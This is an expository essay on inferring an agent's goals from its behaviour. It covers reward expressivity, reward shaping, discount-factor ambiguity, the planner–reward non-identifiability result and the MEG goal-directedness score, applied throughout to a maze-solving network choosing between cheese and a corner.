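Abel and colleagues study rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They prove that some tasks of each of three kinds have no matching reward function: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of paths. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable (always up, always down, always left, always right), but no such reward function ranks all four above every other policy.

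A simpler case shows why. Suppose a mouse passes two junctions, can go left or right at each, and reaches the second junction at the same time either way. We want it to go left at exactly one of them. Since each junction contributes its own reward to the total,

V(left, right) + V(right, left) = V(left, left) + V(right, right)

The two acceptable routes therefore can't both be worth more than the two unacceptable ones, for any discount factor γ. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks can't be expressed even when we can choose both γ and the reward.

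Tasks with no matching reward function also occur outside contrived examples. The researchers tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each condition, using small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some sets had no matching reward function. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes later work that gives exact conditions for when a reward function exists. One result adds two axioms and an assumption to the usual axioms of expected utility, and lets the discount factor vary from one transition to another.

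These theorems have limited relevance to the maze network, which is a single policy. If the reward may depend on actions, a reward function can express any single deterministic policy, except for what it does in situations it never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a counterexample of this type, in which two policies differ only in an unreachable state. They always have the same value at the start, so no reward can rank one above the other. The mouse's behaviour therefore can't rule out every reward function in this broad sense, only a narrower class, such as functions that value two goals and nothing else.

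### Different rewards, same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the general method for inferring a reward or utility function from behaviour. It needs a record of what the agent does and a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule for how a reward function produces a policy. The algorithm searches for a reward function that would produce the recorded behaviour under that rule. The logistic regressions on the maze data are close to a simple case of this method, with logarithmic noise as the behavioural model.

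*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sorts reward functions into groups that produce identical data. We can't identify the right member of a group, however much data we collect. This is harmless when every member implies the same answer to our question, but it is a problem if we want to know what the agent values, or what it would do under conditions where the members imply different behaviour.

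The most familiar ambiguity is scale. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that we can replace a utility function u with a·u + b, where a is greater than zero, without changing any preference. Values of 10 and 12 for the cheese and the corner are therefore equivalent to 100 and 120. They aren't equivalent to 110 and 112, because b has to be added to the discounted total. At γ = 0.9, replacing 10 and 12 with 110 and 112 would move the threshold from −1.7 steps to −0.2.

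#### Reward shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a much larger family of equivalent rewards. Give every state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. When we add up these bonuses along a path, discounting each by its delay, the potentials of all the states in between cancel. Only the first and last remain:

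γⁿ·Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the run ends in a final state with potential 0, every path from the same start changes in value by the same amount, −Φ(first state), so the best path stays the best. "Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" also proves that, apart from rescaling, only additions to the reward based on a potential leave the best behaviour unchanged in every environment.

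The cancellation is essential. Klassen (2016), in slides on the paper, describes a cyclist who loses 1 point for each move and gets a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. Going forward and then back gains 1 point in total, so the cyclist does best by repeating this and never arriving. If each move away from the goal also loses an extra 3 points, the bonus and penalty cancel, and the cyclist does best by heading for the goal.

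In the maze, shaping can change what the mouse appears to care about. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the run ends at whichever goal the mouse reaches first. One mouse values the cheese at 10 and the corner at 12. Another values the cheese at 0 and the corner at 2, but loses 1 with every step. For a path of n steps to a goal that the first mouse values at V, the second mouse's total is

−(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) + γⁿ·(V − 10) = γⁿ·V − 10

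The second mouse's total is always 10 less than the first mouse's, so the two mice make the same choices in every maze. An observer can't tell whether a mouse walks to the cheese because it wants the cheese or because it wants to stop walking.

Boltzmann noise doesn't help, because the choice probabilities depend only on differences between the values of the available actions, and shaping shifts the values of all the actions at a square equally. Restricting the utility function to goal objects would exclude the second mouse's penalty per step, but we would be assuming that exclusion without any evidence from behaviour.

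### Patience or preference

Another ambiguity survives the restriction. If θ is the threshold, the number of extra steps the mouse will accept to reach the cheese, then any discount factor fits as long as

V_c/V_k = γ^(−θ)

A mouse that values the cheese twice as much as the corner and has a discount factor of γ = 0.9 will go for the cheese if it is less than about 6.6 steps further away. The threshold is the same for a mouse that values the cheese about 1.07 times as much with γ = 0.99, or about 1.007 times as much with γ = 0.999. All three mice accept six extra steps and refuse seven.

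More mazes can't separate these mice, because their choices depend only on the threshold. Adding logarithmic noise doesn't help, because the mouse with γ = 0.9 and β = 1 has exactly the same choice probabilities as one with γ = 0.99 and β ≈ 10.5. Under Boltzmann noise, γ can be detected, because adding ten steps to both branches shrinks the log-odds by 65% at γ = 0.9 but by only 10% at γ = 0.99. Whether we can measure the mouse's patience therefore depends on which form of noise we assume.

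We could fix γ at 0.999 because training used that value, but the trained policy may not discount by the same factor. A choice between a 60% chance of getting the cheese and a guarantee of reaching the corner, with both at the same distance, would be more informative. If the mouse maximizes expected value, it should take the gamble when the cheese is worth twice as much as the corner and refuse when the cheese is worth 1.07 times as much. But the Procgen mazes contain no such gambles, and a network that never encountered one in training might respond arbitrarily.

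#### If the discounting is not exponential

Skalse and Abate study inferring a reward from an agent with discount function d₁ and using it to predict behaviour under a different discount function d₂. If d₁ and d₂ give different relative weights to a reward one step away, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under d₁ but different behaviour under d₂. There is also one that produces the same behaviour under d₁ but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with factor γ, unless the relative weight d₁ gives to a reward one step away equals γ.

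For a mouse that discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, that weight is 1/2. Even a perfect record of its behaviour would therefore not reveal the optimal policy under exponential discounting with γ = 0.9, or any other γ except possibly 0.5. A second theorem covers cases like γ = 0.5. If the two discount functions differ at some delay short enough to occur, the same problem arises in at least one environment.

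The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, a softmax rule for choosing actions, and an environment where every run ends within a fixed number of steps. The first theorem also needs at least one state that the agent can make more or less likely through its actions, which nearly every environment has. The maze fits the third assumption poorly because the mouse can walk back and forth. Its runs have a fixed limit only if we treat the time left as part of the state, and the picture doesn't show it.

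The first theorem also applies to two exponential discount factors, as the two equivalent mice above illustrate. They always make the same choices at γ = 0.9, but their predicted choices in the small example maze differ at γ = 0.99. The mouse with no step penalty goes to the corner, which has a value of 10.85, compared with 9.23 for the cheese. The mouse with a step penalty still goes to the cheese, which has a value of −7.73, compared with −7.75 for the corner.

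### Preferences or mistakes

So far, we have assumed that we know how the mouse turns its values into moves. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward function into a policy, including any biases. For every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the reward is.

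A mouse that walks past cheese far from the corner may value such cheese less and plan perfectly. It may value all cheese equally but overestimate the length of the walk to cheese far from the corner. Or it may hate cheese and always choose what it considers the worst option. If we adjust the details, all three descriptions give the same probabilities for the mouse's actions in every maze, so we can't tell which is right by watching the mouse in more mazes.

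The simplest description that fits an agent's behaviour isn't necessarily the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair of planner and reward. A short program can compute the policy from any pair that fits, and another can turn the policy into a trivial pair, such as one that rewards the policy's own actions. The trivial pairs are therefore always among the simplest. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise it also adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity doesn't distinguish an agent that loves cheese from one that hates it.

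The argument requires a programming language in which these conversions are short, which seems a mild condition. The authors also claim that any sensible account of a human is more complex than the trivial pairs. They support this claim with qualitative arguments about human biases, and it may not apply to a maze network. They conclude that we need "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what counts as roughly rational that we can't get from observation.

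The natural assumptions about the mouse are that it tends to go where it expects more value and that it measures steps correctly. Researchers can partly test the second assumption by examining the network. If they found an internal estimate of path length that was too high for cheese far from the corner, that mistake would explain the behaviour better than the preference does. Nobody has found such an estimate so far.

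The same argument about program length limits how well a short utility function can fit the mouse's behaviour. A short program recovers the policy from any pair that fits exactly, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Unless the behaviour is itself very simple, a function with three or four numbers can only approximate it, and the useful question is how closely.

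### Measuring how well a utility function predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett into a formula. Dennett held that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares predictions based on a utility function U with random guessing:

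MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( ln π_β(action) − ln(1/number of actions) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E_π averages over what the policy π does. The predictor π_β maximizes U noisily and is the most random of all the policies that achieve the same expected utility. This avoids adding assumptions beyond the goal. Choosing the best β allows for agents of any skill level.

In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best predictor has β = ln 2 and assigns an 80% probability to the mouse going towards the cheese. Its average log-probability is 0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for a coin flip. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for one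 choice between two actions.

Multiplying U by a constant doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. Since β can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a sign could separate the two cases.

If we don't know the utility function, the score is the highest that any function in a chosen class achieves. The choice of class determines how informative the score is. If the class includes functions that reward the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the uninformative result from the beginning of this section. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over other variables, such as the agent's location.

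Their experiments also show that the utility function that best predicts an agent's behaviour may not be the one it is maximizing. They computed optimal policies for a 4×10 grid with a cliff and gradually widened the goal region from one square to four in each direction. The score for the true reward fell, since reaching a larger region is weaker evidence of aiming for it. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that valued only those squares predicted its moves better than the true reward did.

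The score also depends on where the agent goes, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them to spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal should keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change, whereas a spurious one may predict well only in familiar conditions.

For the maze mouse, adding up the score over all decisions would hide the important one, which is the choice at the fork. Most squares on its route are in corridors, where any sensible utility function predicts that it will keep walking. Two functions would both get most of their score from the corridors, even if their predictions at the fork were completely different.

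*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares an agent's performance on a given task with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means performance no better than random. This separates lack of effort from lack of skill, but we have to know the task in advance, so we can't use it to learn how the mouse weighs two goals.

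Limited skill at reaching distant goals can also look like time discounting. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the share of correct moves falls steadily as the distance to the goal grows, up to about 20 steps. Each grid has only one goal, so this decline can't be a preference for nearer rewards. After the researchers controlled for grid size and wall density, distance had a significant effect only in the larger grids.

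### A fair comparison on the same mazes

We can adapt the MEG score to compare the discounted fixed-value model, a richer utility function and the shard formula. Each candidate predicts the probability p that the mouse's first move at the fork is towards the cheese. The network's actual probability, counting only the moves into the two branches, is q. The candidate's gain over a coin flip in that maze is

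q·ln p + (1 − q)·ln(1 − p) + ln 2

We fit each candidate on one set of mazes, then measure its average gain on a different set. The average is highest when p = q in every maze, so we also know how much there was to predict.

Suppose two unseen mazes have the same step distances, but the cheese is near the corner in maze A and far from it in maze B. The probabilities here are invented to illustrate the calculation:

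| | Maze A | Maze B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's actual probability | 80% | 40% | 0.106 |
| Layout-dependent values | 75% | 45% | 0.100 |
| Discounted fixed-value model | 60% | 60% | 0.020 |

The discounted fixed-value model ignores where the cheese is, so it has to give both mazes the same probability. The best-fitting probability is 60%, which leaves a gap of 0.08.

A candidate might lose just because we paired it with the wrong form of noise, so each should get the same choice of noise rules. We can also fit a flexible curve whose only inputs are d_c and d_k. With enough data, its score is roughly the best possible for any model with fixed goal values, any discount curve, and noise that depends only on the step distances. If a short formula that includes the cheese's distance from the corner beats this curve on unseen mazes, the whole family of models based on steps alone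 has failed.

The test mazes should be new. Researchers have already used the 5,239 mazes to decide which distances matter, so the layout-dependent formula has an advantage on them even if we split them again. Generating new mazes takes almost no effort.

Testing on new mazes penalizes extra parameters only slightly. With about 4,200 mazes for fitting and one recorded run in each, an unnecessary parameter lowers the expected score by roughly 1/(2 × 4,200), or 0.0001. A richer function will therefore score higher whenever its extra term captures even a tiny real effect. The size of the gain matters more than which function scores highest, and a gain of 0.001 would be a poor reason to give up the simpler model.

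Random mazes are also the easiest test, because their distances are correlated in the same way as in the mazes used for fitting. We should score the candidates, without refitting them, on hand-edited mazes, on mazes larger than those used for fitting, and on every square along the branch to the cheese. The squares on the branch are especially important for separating the shard formula from layout-dependent values, because we can't separate the two by their scores at the fork if they make the same predictions there.

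The hardest test would be to fix the numbers before looking at the behaviour. According to *Math for AI safety*, a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance, but we don't have one yet. A modest version for the maze agent would be to predict the 15×15 network's choices from its training mazes, using a shard-weakening rate estimated only on the 5×5 network.
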